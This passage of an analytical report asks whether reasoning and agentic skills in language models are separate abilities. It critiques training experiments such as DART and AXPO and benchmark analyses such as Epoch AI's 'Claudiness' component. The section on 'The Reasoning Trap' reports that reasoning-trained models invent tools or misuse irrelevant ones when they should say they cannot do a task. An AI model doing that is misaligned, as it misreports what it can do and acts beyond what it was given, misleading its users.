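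| ALFWorld, imitation then reinforcement learning | GPQA Diamond | +0.84 | 8 billion | Liu and colleagues |
| ALFWorld, critical training | GPQA Diamond | +1.85 | 8 billion | Liu and colleagues |
| ALFWorld, critical training | MATH-500 | +0.80 | 8 billion | Liu and colleagues |
| Mathematics, reinforcement learning | ALFWorld | +10.30 | 4 billion | Yuan and colleagues |
| Mathematics, reinforcement learning | WebShop, partial credit | +13.46 | 4 billion | Yuan and colleagues |
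| Mathematics and games, reward for each move | ALFWorld | +14.78 | 4 billion | Yuan and colleagues |
| Airline and retail service, reward for each action | Telecom service | +2.3 | 8 billion | Yuan and colleagues |
| Mathematics, reinforcement learning | ACPBench, planning | +54.7 | 14 billion | Huan and colleagues |
| Mathematics, imitation | ACPBench, planning | +57.9 to +58.6 | 14 billion | Huan and colleagues |

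## DART and related experiments: reasoning and tool use in competition

Transfer between reasoning and agent tasks was often weak. This doesn't count against joint training, since two abilities that don't help each other might still develop together without loss. But Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* that a model learns both reasoning and tool use less well than it could when it learns them in the same trajectories. If so, a joint run could still produce both abilities, but developers would have a reason to separate them.

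### Six versions of one model

Li and colleagues start from Search-R1, a published recipe for training a model to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. The model reasons, writes a search query between two markers, reads the top three passages and continues, with at most four actions per attempt. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if its answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. As in ReTool and rStar2-Agent, the reward applies to every token the model wrote.

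To tell the two abilities apart, the researchers label the tokens in a search query as tool use and all other tokens the model writes as reasoning. They then compare six versions of one model.

| Version | How it works |
|---|---|
| Base | The original model, without this training |
| Reasoning-only | Only reasoning tokens change the parameters |
| Tool-only | Only query tokens change the parameters |
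| Joint | All of the model's tokens change the parameters |
| Reasoning hybrid | The reasoning-only model writes the reasoning, and the base model writes the queries |
| Tool hybrid | The base model writes the reasoning, and the tool-only model writes the queries |

The reasoning-only and tool-only models still practise on complete trajectories, with both reasoning and searches, but training masks the unwanted tokens.

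Each version answers each question 50 times. The researchers convert the version's success rate on that question, s, into log-odds, logit(s) = log(s/(1 − s)), which is 0 at 50% and about 2.2 at 90%. They treat the log-odds as the sum of λ₁ for the base model, λ₂ for tool use, λ₃ for reasoning, and an interaction term for each pair, such as λ₂₃ for tool use and reasoning. Six versions give six equations in six unknowns, so the researchers can solve for the effects exactly on each question.

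The interaction between reasoning and tool use is mostly negative across several question sets and three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, while the interactions between the base model and each single ability are mostly positive. Li and colleagues interpret the negative values as interference.

### What a negative coefficient can mean

The paper doesn't write λ₂₃ as a formula, but one follows from the table of which effects apply to which version:

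$$\begin{aligned}
\operatorname{logit}(s_{\text{base}})&=\lambda_1\\
\operatorname{logit}(s_{\text{tool}})&=\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_{12}\\
\operatorname{logit}(s_{\text{reasoning}})&=\lambda_1+\lambda_3+\lambda_{13}\\
\operatorname{logit}(s_{\text{joint}})&=\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3+\lambda_{12}+\lambda_{13}+\lambda_{23}
\end{aligned}$$

Subtracting the second and third lines from the fourth, and adding back the first, leaves

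$$\lambda_{23}=\operatorname{logit}(s_{\text{joint}})-\operatorname{logit}(s_{\text{tool}})-\operatorname{logit}(s_{\text{reasoning}})+\operatorname{logit}(s_{\text{base}}).$$

The two hybrids drop out of the calculation, and the result is negative whenever the joint model's gain over the base model is smaller than the sum of the two separate gains.

The method can count a question as a case of interference even when joint training works best. Suppose, hypothetically, that the joint model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, the tool-only and reasoning-only models 80% each, and the base model 30%. Then λ₂₃ is 2.197 − 1.386 − 1.386 − 0.847, or about −1.42, which the method counts as interference. The joint model would have to answer correctly 97.4% of the time to bring λ₂₃ up to zero.

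A negative value may therefore just reflect diminishing returns. If either kind of training alone teaches the model to get a date right, training on both adds no further gain on that date. The coefficient doesn't show whether a negative value comes from this or from real damage.

With fifty answers per question, scores also have a ceiling. Suppose the two single-ability models each get 48 answers right and the base model gets 25. Even if the joint model gets all 50 right, its coefficient is about −1.3 under a common form of smoothing, which adds half a success and half a failure to keep the log-odds finite. Li and colleagues report that the negative values cluster on questions with high accuracy. They take this to mean that interference affects questions that each ability can handle alone, but a ceiling would produce much the same pattern.

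So the mostly negative coefficients are poor evidence of harm. Li and colleagues also ran a more direct and convincing test, comparing the joint model with a pair of models, one trained to write the reasoning and the other to write the queries.

### Gradients at right angles

Li and colleagues explain the interference by comparing gradients. For each of 16 attempts at a question, they calculated one gradient from the reasoning tokens and another from the query tokens. The two were nearly at right angles, while gradients from the same type of token in different attempts were much closer in direction. They conclude that adding the reasoning and query gradients pushes the model in a "compromise direction" that suits neither ability.

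However, a right angle is not a conflict. If training takes a small step of size η along the sum, the benefit from the reasoning part is, to first order,

$$\eta\, g_r\cdot(g_r+g_a)=\eta\,\lVert g_r\rVert^2+\eta\, g_r\cdot g_a=\eta\,\lVert g_r\rVert^2,$$

because the inner product of orthogonal vectors is zero. This is exactly what a step along g_r alone would give. The query tokens neither help nor hurt. For harm, the angle has to be wider than 90 degrees, as with the conflicting mathematics and chat gradients that Cai and colleagues corrected. Their gradient surgery would leave orthogonal gradients unchanged.

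Joint training slows each ability's progress if every step has a fixed length, which is roughly how Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, behaves. If the two abilities' gradients are orthogonal and equal in length, each ability makes 1/√2, or about 0.71, of the progress per step that it would make alone. In this simplified picture, about 141 joint steps take each ability as far as 100 steps of training on its own. The slowdown needn't make the finished model any worse.

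Even the word "compromise" is debatable, because the reasoning and query tokens have the same reward. This makes g_r and g_a two parts of one gradient, and their sum is the direction in which that reward rises fastest. If the two parts are orthogonal and equal in length, a step along their sum raises the reward 1.41 times as much as a step of the same size along either part alone. This calculation holds only for small steps, and conflicts could still build up over a long run. But orthogonal gradients by themselves suggest that the two abilities are nearly independent in training, which fits the separate-production claim better than the claim that they compete.

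### DART's two adapters

Li and colleagues' remedy, Disentangled Action-Reasoning Tuning (DART), gives each type of token its own parameters. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a model without changing its original parameters. A layer normally multiplies its input h by a large matrix W. LoRA freezes W and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A. Training changes only B and A. For a 2,000-by-2,000 matrix, a rank-8 LoRA adapter has 32,000 trainable numbers instead of 4 million.

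DART attaches two such adapters to every linear layer, and each token uses one of them:

$$h'=Wh+B_uA_uh,\qquad u\in\{\text{reasoning},\ \text{tool use}\}.$$

An attempt goes as follows:

1. The model reasons about the question with the reasoning adapter switched on.
2. It writes the marker that opens a search, and a fixed rule switches to the tool adapter, which stays on while the model writes the query.
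3. The search engine returns its passages, and the model goes back to the reasoning adapter to interpret them.
4. The final answer earns a reward, which updates each adapter through its own tokens only.

The scores below are average exact-match accuracy, except in the database query row, where the query has to return the right result. MixLoRA also uses several adapters, but it learns to blend them, so their updates mix.

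| Starting model | Joint training | MixLoRA | DART | DART's lead over joint training, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | 0.303 | 0.325 | 0.405 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.362 | 0.399 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 0.350 | 0.402 | 0.416 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.396 | 0.395 | 0.420 | 2.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.443 | 0.444 | 0.464 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base, four question sets | 0.480 | 0.472 | 0.497 | 1.7 |
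| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, database queries | 0.716 | 0.692 | 0.731 | 1.5 |

DART has the highest score in every row, but its lead shrinks from 10 points to less than 2 as the models get larger. Part of the largest lead seems to come from a weak joint training run. Search-R1 did worse when trained from the 3-billion-parameter base model than from the instruction-tuned version, while DART did about equally well from both. Most of the gap was on questions that require facts from several documents, where Search-R1 averaged 0.171 and DART averaged 0.324.

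Two controls strengthen the case for separation. A single rank-16 adapter, which has as many trainable parameters as DART's two rank-8 adapters, did about as well as Search-R1, so DART's advantage doesn't come from extra parameters. A system of two complete models, one for reasoning and one for queries, did about as well as DART, scoring 0.7306 on database queries to DART's 0.7309. Li and colleagues treat that system as an upper bound on what separation can achieve.

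Separate parameters helped in this setup, but training lasted only 100 steps, so the results don't show that shared parameters would have limited the model permanently. DART's two adapters don't have to share a step, so they avoid the slowdown that orthogonal gradients would cause in a shared adapter. The controls vary the number of parameters but not the length of training. A shared adapter trained for 141 steps might catch up. If it still lagged far behind, the case for lasting interference would be much stronger.

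### Separate parameters, shared practice

Li and colleagues also tested each adapter alone, using the base model for the rest, and compared it with the corresponding hybrid. Natural Questions mostly requires one fact per question, while HotpotQA requires several.

| Reasoning | Queries | Natural Questions, 3B | HotpotQA, 3B | Natural Questions, 7B | HotpotQA, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-only model | Base model | 0.435 | 0.324 | 0.438 | 0.327 |
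| DART's reasoning adapter | Base model | 0.448 | 0.359 | 0.449 | 0.412 |
| Base model | Tool-only model | 0.248 | 0.212 | 0.305 | 0.255 |
| Base model | DART's tool adapter | 0.372 | 0.283 | 0.378 | 0.332 |

The paper says this confirms that joint training degrades each ability. That seems to be a misreading, because joint training can't have degraded the reasoning-only and tool-only models, which were never updated on both types of token. While each of them trained, the other ability didn't improve. The tool adapter trained alongside reasoning that kept improving, and with the smaller model it scored 12 points higher than the tool-only model on Natural Questions. If anything, the table suggests that the two abilities benefit from developing together, provided they have separate parameters. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the adapters, unlike the specialist models, were trained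 with a frozen backbone and a higher learning rate.

The reasoning adapter also accounts for most of what the system learned. It beats Search-R1 on both question sets at both model sizes even when the untrained base model writes the queries. At 3 billion parameters, adding the tool adapter raises the score by less than one point on Natural Questions and by 3 to 4 points on HotpotQA. Zhai and colleagues similarly found that their search agent improved mainly in how it used information.

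This depends partly on what the experiment labels as reasoning. The model writes the marker that opens a search while the reasoning adapter is still on, so the decision to search counts as reasoning. Interpreting the results and deciding when to stop also count as reasoning, which leaves "tool use" meaning little more than wording the query. The reasoning adapter therefore handles much of what separates an agent from a chatbot, so the division between the adapters doesn't match the one between Reasoners and Agents.

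DART therefore supports the separate-production claim only in a narrow sense. One system can keep its reasoning and query-writing in different parameters, but both sets were trained on the same trajectories with the same reward. The tasks are also short, with at most four actions, and the largest model has 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show how training would go for a much larger model on tasks that last for hours.

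### Giving reasoning and actions different rewards

*MCPDisCo* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment, also changes the rewards. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to work with 527 tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside software. They rewarded reasoning tokens for relevant and coherent text and action tokens for valid and correct tool calls. They also applied gradient surgery to both gradients whenever the two conflicted.

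They found that the gradients stayed near a right angle for most of training and conflicted only occasionally. They also interpret gradient conflict more cautiously than Li and colleagues do, noting that it does not establish that one ability gets worse as the other improves. They describe the trade-off as a failure of joint learning, "not an inherent incompatibility".

The original model succeeded at 15 of 95 everyday tasks, a version trained without separate rewards at 23, and the full method at 25. Each version had only one training run, so a difference of two tasks is no evidence that separating the rewards helped. The reasoning reward is also crude. It counts keywords from the user's request and measures how similar neighbouring sentences are, so a fluent but wrong argument could score well.

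The same study also found that training made the model more dependent on written reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the original model's successes fell from 15 to 14, while the trained model's fell from 25 to 16. Training therefore added 10 successes with reasoning on but only 2 with it off. As with MiniMax-M2, this may be because the model was trained with reasoning on, not because agents need it in general.

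### The Thinking-Acting Gap

These experiments examined what a model learns from its tool calls, but when tools are optional, a model may not make enough calls to learn from. In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026) trained models that reason about images and can choose to run Python, search the web or zoom in on part of a picture. With GRPO, the models used a tool in about 27% of attempts at the start, and the share stayed between 20% and 35% throughout training. The researchers call the underlying imbalance the Thinking-Acting Gap. Thinking is the model's safe default, while a tool call is a short piece of text with results that the model can't control.

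GRPO does little to correct the imbalance. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question. Two use a tool and fail, and three of the other six succeed. The average reward is 0.375, so the tool calls get a negative advantage and become less likely, even if the question needs a tool and the calls contained only a small mistake. If all eight attempts fail, the calls get no training signal.

Kang and colleagues report that for about 40% of questions, every tool-using attempt failed, compared with about 25% for attempts without tools. This comparison may understate how reliable tool use is, because there are fewer tool-using attempts and a small group is more likely to fail completely. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, two attempts would both fail 25% of the time, but six would all fail less than 2% of the time. Whatever their cause, these failures still affect training, because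 a group without a successful tool call can't reinforce one.

The low starting rate can also be explained by the models' earlier training. Before reinforcement learning, they had imitated 64,000 examples, about a quarter of which contained a tool call, and they then used tools about a quarter of the time. The gap could partly be a habit copied from the examples rather than a general feature of reasoning models.

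The proposed remedy, AXPO, gives failed tool calls another chance:

1. It looks for questions where every tool-using attempt failed.
2. It keeps the model's thinking up to the start of the tool call and has the model write the call and everything after it again, several times.
3. If any new attempt succeeds, training also rewards the thinking that led up to it.

At each training step, this rescued about 12% of the failed groups. Tool use rose by 28 percentage points over the run. On nine benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 62.3%, compared with 60.5% for ordinary GRPO after the same imitation training. The gain was 2.9 points on visual perception tests but only 0.6 on reasoning tests. Simply giving the model a bonus for using tools lowered the average on a smaller set of four benchmarks from 51.9% to 50.8%.

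AXPO works because a model's thinking doesn't fully determine what it does next. When Kang and colleagues held the thinking fixed and sampled the next tool call 16 times, the calls had about three distinct purposes on average. A model can therefore have a sound plan and still act badly on it, which is some reason to score the plan and the action separately.

In a more extreme case, a model almost stopped using its tool while its answers improved. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) took a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to zoom in on images and trained it further on questions about three-dimensional space, such as which of two objects is higher. The share of attempts that used the tool fell from about 20% to 2%, while accuracy rose to 59.2%. The same thing happened with a larger set of questions. ReTool's model, by contrast, came to use code in nearly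 every response. Joint training evidently increases tool use when the tool saves a lot of work, such as pages of arithmetic, and reduces it when the tool adds little to what the model can already see in the image.

This complicates step 4 of the joint-training argument, because the model's answers improved during the run even as it came to zoom in only rarely. It may still be able to zoom in competently when told to. Kim and colleagues also trained a version that could never use the tool, and it reached 58.1%. They infer that early tool use acts as scaffolding for later reasoning without tools. A gap of 1.1 points between two training runs is weak evidence for this, given how much such runs can vary.

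### More reasoning, more invented tool calls

Reasoning training can also make a model act when it shouldn't. No controlled experiment had tied o3's imaginary actions to its training, but *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) provides a control for much smaller models. Its test is built around 296 tools. In one half, the user asks for a tool by name but the model has no tools. In the other half, the model has one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both cases, the model should say that it can't do the job. Another model judges whether the response invents a tool or misuses the irrelevant one.

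The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tool tasks with reinforcement learning, both with and without written reasoning before each tool call. The data, reward and other settings were the same.

| Version | Failures with no tools | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Reward on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
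| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues attribute the jump in the last row to the reasoning step. That is plausible, but the model that reasoned also learned the training task far better, and any model that becomes very good at calling tools might call them too readily. Better learning may not be the whole explanation, though, because the reasoning model's reward rose about four times as much as the direct version's, while its failures with no tools rose about eight times as much. A fairer comparison would use an earlier checkpoint of the reasoning run, from when its reward matched the direct version's 0.28.

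Their mathematics experiment avoids this problem by training the same starting model with GRPO on school mathematics problems, without any tools. Failures on both halves of the test still rose as training went on. Training on reasoning alone can therefore change how a model acts. That counts against treating reasoning and acting as fully independent, although the effect here is harmful.

The researchers looked for a cause by comparing the model's internal activity before and after the mathematics training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity was above 0.9 for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 for the tool requests in the early and middle layers. They suggest that reasoning training disrupts the network's handling of tools in particular. But they compared the tool requests only with the kind of problem the model had trained on. Questions on other subjects, such as cooking, might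 have shown the same drop, in which case the change would have little to do with tools.

A model can also become more skilled at using tools but less restrained about calling them. The version that learned to reason before calling tools rose from 13.6% to 23.5% on a part of BFCL that tests multi-turn function calls, but its rate of invented calls also rose sharply. A benchmark that always supplies the right tool would show only the improvement. A single tool-use score for an "Agents" rung could therefore hide a serious fault.

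Telling the trained model not to use tools it didn't have reduced its failure rate when it had no tools only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Training it on pairs of responses, with the honest one marked as better, brought the rate down to 55.8% but cut its reward on the tool task from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues call this trade-off fundamental, which is too strong a conclusion from two remedies tried on one model. In their own tests, when Qwen3-8B had no tools, it invented them in only 5.4% of cases with its thinking mode on, compared with 4.1% with it off. When it had an irrelevant tool, though, turning thinking on raised its failure rate from 36.2% to 56.8%.

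## Epoch AI's benchmark analysis: one ability or several

Benchmark tables cover far more models than training experiments do, but with much less control, and they bear mainly on the separate-measurement claim. If reasoning tests and agent tests always ranked models in the same order, separate rungs for the two would add little information to one overall score. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes such a score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for what a single score leaves out.

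### Principal component analysis with four models

Principal component analysis finds a few weighted sums of test scores that capture as much of the difference between models as possible. In an invented example, two companies each release one model in 2024 and another in 2026.

| Model | Company | Year | Mathematics | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 2024 | 35 | 25 |
| B | Second | 2024 | 25 | 35 |
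| C | First | 2026 | 75 | 65 |
| D | Second | 2026 | 65 | 75 |

Both tests average 50. If a model scores m in mathematics and a on agent tasks, its position on a component is

$$c = w_1(m-50)+w_2(a-50),\qquad w_1^2+w_2^2=1.$$

The first component has the weights that spread the models out most, measured by the variance of c (the average of c², since c averages zero). Here both weights are 0.71, which puts the 2024 models at −28 and the 2026 models at +28, with a variance of 800. The second component has to be at right angles to the first, so its weights are 0.71 and −0.71. It puts the first company's models at +7 and the second company's at −7, with a variance of 50. The first component therefore accounts for 800/850, or 94%, of the total variance.

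Yet C is better than D at mathematics but worse at agent tasks, which couldn't happen if a single ability determined both scores. So the first component can dominate even when there are two distinct abilities. Its dominance may only mean that the models differ more in overall strength than in what they are best at.

### Claude at one end and GPT-5 at the other

Epoch AI applied the method to benchmarks created since 2023 and to models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half the variance. All twelve benchmarks Epoch AI lists for that component have positive weights, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. SWE-bench Verified has a weight of 0.23, so models that do well on GPQA Diamond's science questions also tend to do well at repairing software.

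To see which components were more than noise, the institute compared them with components from random data of the same shape. Only the first stood out clearly. The second was of borderline significance, with these largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Simulated office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
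| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Visual physics puzzles | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Extremely hard mathematics | −0.26 |

The five models highest on this component were all versions of Claude, from Sonnet 3.5 to Opus 4, hence the name "Claudiness". The five lowest were all OpenAI models, with GPT-5 at the bottom.

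The negative end of this component has more to do with vision than with reasoning. Squaring the weights gives each benchmark's share of the component, and the two vision tests have about three times the share of the mathematics test. The OpenAI models at that end also include GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, and o4-mini, which learned to reason and use tools together. So the component separates two companies' models better than it separates reasoners from agents. GPT-5's low position means that it does worse on agent tests than its overall strength would suggest, which doesn't make it a worse agent than Sonnet 3.5.

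Two of Epoch AI's methods probably made the scores look more uniform than they are. Many models hadn't taken every test, so Epoch AI filled each gap with an estimate from the five most similar models. It also used the best score when a model had several reasoning settings, which hides differences between abilities. For example, DeepSeek-V4's contest mathematics scores collapsed without extended reasoning, while its software repair scores dropped fairly little.

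### The "deep" and "contingent" readings

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can make progress only by raising it. In a "contingent" world, there are many abilities, each needing its own work, and scores rise together because developers fund work on all of them to meet customer demand. AlphaGo, which was superhuman at go and could do nothing else, resembles the contingent case. Early language models are closer to the deep one, because they were trained only to predict web text and still overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

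Both worlds produce roughly the same table of scores. If s is model m's score on test k, measured from the test's average, then in either world

$$s_{mk}\approx a_k c_m+\text{noise},$$

where a_k is how strongly the test responds to c_m. In the deep world c_m is the model's one ability. In the contingent world it is the amount of work that the developer put into everything. Principal component analysis estimates c_m without identifying what it is.

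Joint training makes the two readings even harder to tell apart. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 on mathematics, science, software engineering and search simultaneously. A model trained on the same mixture for twice as long would probably score higher on all four, even if training in one field never helped another, because it would get more training in each. If training did carry over between fields, the scores would also rise together. DeepSeek trains specialists separately, but merging them creates the same ambiguity because the finished model combines training from every field. Separating the readings requires changing one kind of training at a time, as in the transfer experiments, where the gains were often small or hard to interpret.

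Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI sees developers' heavy spending on specialised training environments as stronger evidence, though it grants that skills learned there might still generalise well. That weighting seems fair, because one company's preferences, seen in a component of borderline significance, are limited evidence.

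It also suggests testing whether an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for follows the general component. This is hard because outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell which benchmarks count as unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which would bias the choice of benchmark.

If the deep reading is right, "Reasoners" and "Agents" are levels of the same ability, and agents come later only because their tasks are harder. If the contingent reading is right, the order of the ladder's rungs depends partly on what companies decide to pay for.

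### Rank correlations and release dates

Epoch AI has also measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the models that took both. It used Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order.

The median correlation over all pairs was 0.73. The institute's summary gives a median of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The institute's description of the analysis swaps these two figures and gives the number of benchmarks as 15, while the summary gives 17. The summary's order is probably correct, because it fits the accompanying statement that correlations are "nearly as high" across categories as within them.

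The categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". There was no category for agent tasks, so the 0.68 doesn't measure how well reasoning tests agree with agent tests specifically. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. With five models, swapping two neighbours in one ranking lowers the correlation by 0.1, which is about the difference between the two medians. However, a median over more than a hundred pairs is steadier than the correlation for any single pair.

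Differences in release date inflate the agreement between benchmarks. In the invented example, the rank correlation between mathematics and agent tasks is 0.6 across all four models, but −1 within each year. This can also happen in real data when a benchmark covers a long period. METR's time-horizon results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and the later model would outscore the earlier one on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from another benchmark's.

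Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, estimated how much of the agreement between test scores comes from models' release dates. Across 19 models and five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and short programs, the first component explained 90% of the variance. After he subtracted each test's trend over time, it still explained 77%. Improvement over time therefore accounts for only a small part of the agreement, at least on these five tests, none of which involves agent work.

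Krakauer also argues that specialised abilities lie beneath the general one. After he removes the first component, most of the remaining correlations between tests are negative, averaging −0.24. But arithmetic alone would produce a similar average. When the five tests have nearly equal weights, removing the component makes each model's remaining scores add up to about zero, and the average correlation between the tests is then roughly −0.25 whatever the models are like. His two clusters, "reasoning" and "execution", are more informative than the average, but "execution" means school arithmetic and short Python functions, which are very different from working as an agent.

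### Reasoning scores as predictors of agent scores

*AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of agent skills that involve images, offers a more direct comparison. Its rank correlation was 0.59 with GPQA Diamond and 0.67 with MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images. The paper says that the rankings "diverge substantially", whereas Epoch AI described a median cross-category correlation of 0.68 as a high degree of agreement. The correlations are closer than these descriptions suggest, and both sets of results are compatible with two abilities that usually rise together but that some models have in quite different proportions.

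*PACE* (2026) argues that agent scores should be predictable from cheaper tests because both draw on the same capabilities. SWE-bench, for instance, requires planning, writing code and checking it, and ordinary tests measure each of these. The argument is reasonable, but an agent also has to recover from its own errors over many steps, and a list of component skills may leave that out.

*APTBench* (2025) reports the opposite, that general benchmarks predict agent performance poorly. Its explanation is that many models already had high and similar scores on the general tests, and a test can't predict which models will be better agents if they all score about the same on it. This weakens the result as evidence for a separate agent ability. The same analysis notes that a few models did well on every agent benchmark it covered, which might reflect a common agentic skill or just that those models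 are good in general.

### Earlier factor analyses

Factor analysis, a close relative of principal component analysis, tries to infer hidden abilities from the correlations between tests. Its results for language models have varied. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists as language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The factors were correlated, with a correlation of 0.51 between reasoning and comprehension. Ilić found only one factor the same year. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also reports a single factor, which accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

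The ADeLe Team, which prefers to score models on 18 abilities defined in advance, blames the disagreement on changing populations of models and narrow sets of tests. Factor analysis can detect an ability only if models differ in it, so it misses any ability that all of them have or all of them lack. In 2023 hardly any language model could work for long as an agent, so an agent factor was unlikely to appear then, even if agency is quite distinct from reasoning. The number of factors therefore depends on which models and tests are analyzed, and isn't a safe basis for a ladder meant to last for years.

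### A version of the index with four axes

Around the end of August 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI extended the ECI from one axis to four. They also added groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, treating each group as another model. A single axis couldn't describe both people and models, because most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and doctoral science questions nearly impossible, while many models show the opposite pattern.

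Each model or group has four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Its expected score on benchmark b is

$$g_b+(1-g_b)\,\sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{4}a_{bk}\theta_k-d_b\Big),$$

where g_b is the score from guessing, a_bk is how much ability k counts on that benchmark, d_b is the difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
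|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract puzzles | About level with skilled generalists, behind experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, chemistry and biology questions | Ahead of every group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index and other long tasks | Just reaching skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests, mostly saturated | Unknown, as recent models haven't taken them |

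Agentic skill has one axis here, and reasoning has two, science questions and abstract puzzles. Models became strong at science questions well before they became strong agents, which fits the order claim. But they reached a skilled generalist's level at abstract puzzles and agentic tasks at about the same time. The researchers forecast that agents will pass a committee of experts by mid-2027, a year before models pass the best human performers at puzzles. Whether Reasoners come before Agents may therefore depend on which reasoning test a ladder uses. The researchers say that the science result reflects breadth of recall more than an ability to do research.

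The four axes are less certain than the table suggests. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and different runs of the analysis produced different axes until the researchers added assumptions, such as that each new release in a model family usually improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a one-axis version, but part of that advantage must come from including people in the data, because their pattern of strengths is very different from the models'.

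The formula also can't test the dependence claim, because it adds the abilities together, so enough agentic skill can make up for any lack of reasoning. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark needs all of its skills at once, which is closer to the dependence claim, but the calculation did not converge.

### One company's models on two axes

A series of releases from one company would be more informative than a single table. If agent scores kept rising while reasoning scores stayed flat, on reasoning tests that still had room for improvement, one underlying ability couldn't explain both trends.

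Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes indices that come close to allowing this test. Epoch holds its estimates of benchmark difficulty fixed and recalculates a model's capability from mathematics benchmarks alone (Math-ECI) or software-engineering benchmarks alone (SWE-ECI). A model with a Math-ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. The method forces every domain's index to rise at the same overall pace, so the indices wouldn't show it if the whole industry stopped improving at software but kept improving at mathematics. They can still show whether one company's models are improving faster or slower in a domain than everyone else's.

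Claude is the best-documented case. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude's lead in software held across most generations, while its shortfall in mathematics seemed to be shrinking, to within a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in early 2026, and Fable 5 later reached 88% on the second version of the set. Claude's relative position thus changed in mathematics but stayed roughly the same in software, which is a mild form of the pattern that a single ability can't explain. The weakness in hard mathematics that helped define Claudiness was also not permanent.

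By September 2026 the two leading companies' models ranked in opposite order in math and software engineering. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra had a record Math-ECI of 170, but its SWE-ECI of 164 was below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. That three-point gap is modest. When the general index launched, Epoch AI estimated that five points corresponded to about a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, so three points would correspond to tasks about 50% longer. Software engineering is also only a stand-in for agency, since Epoch AI has no separate index for agent tasks.
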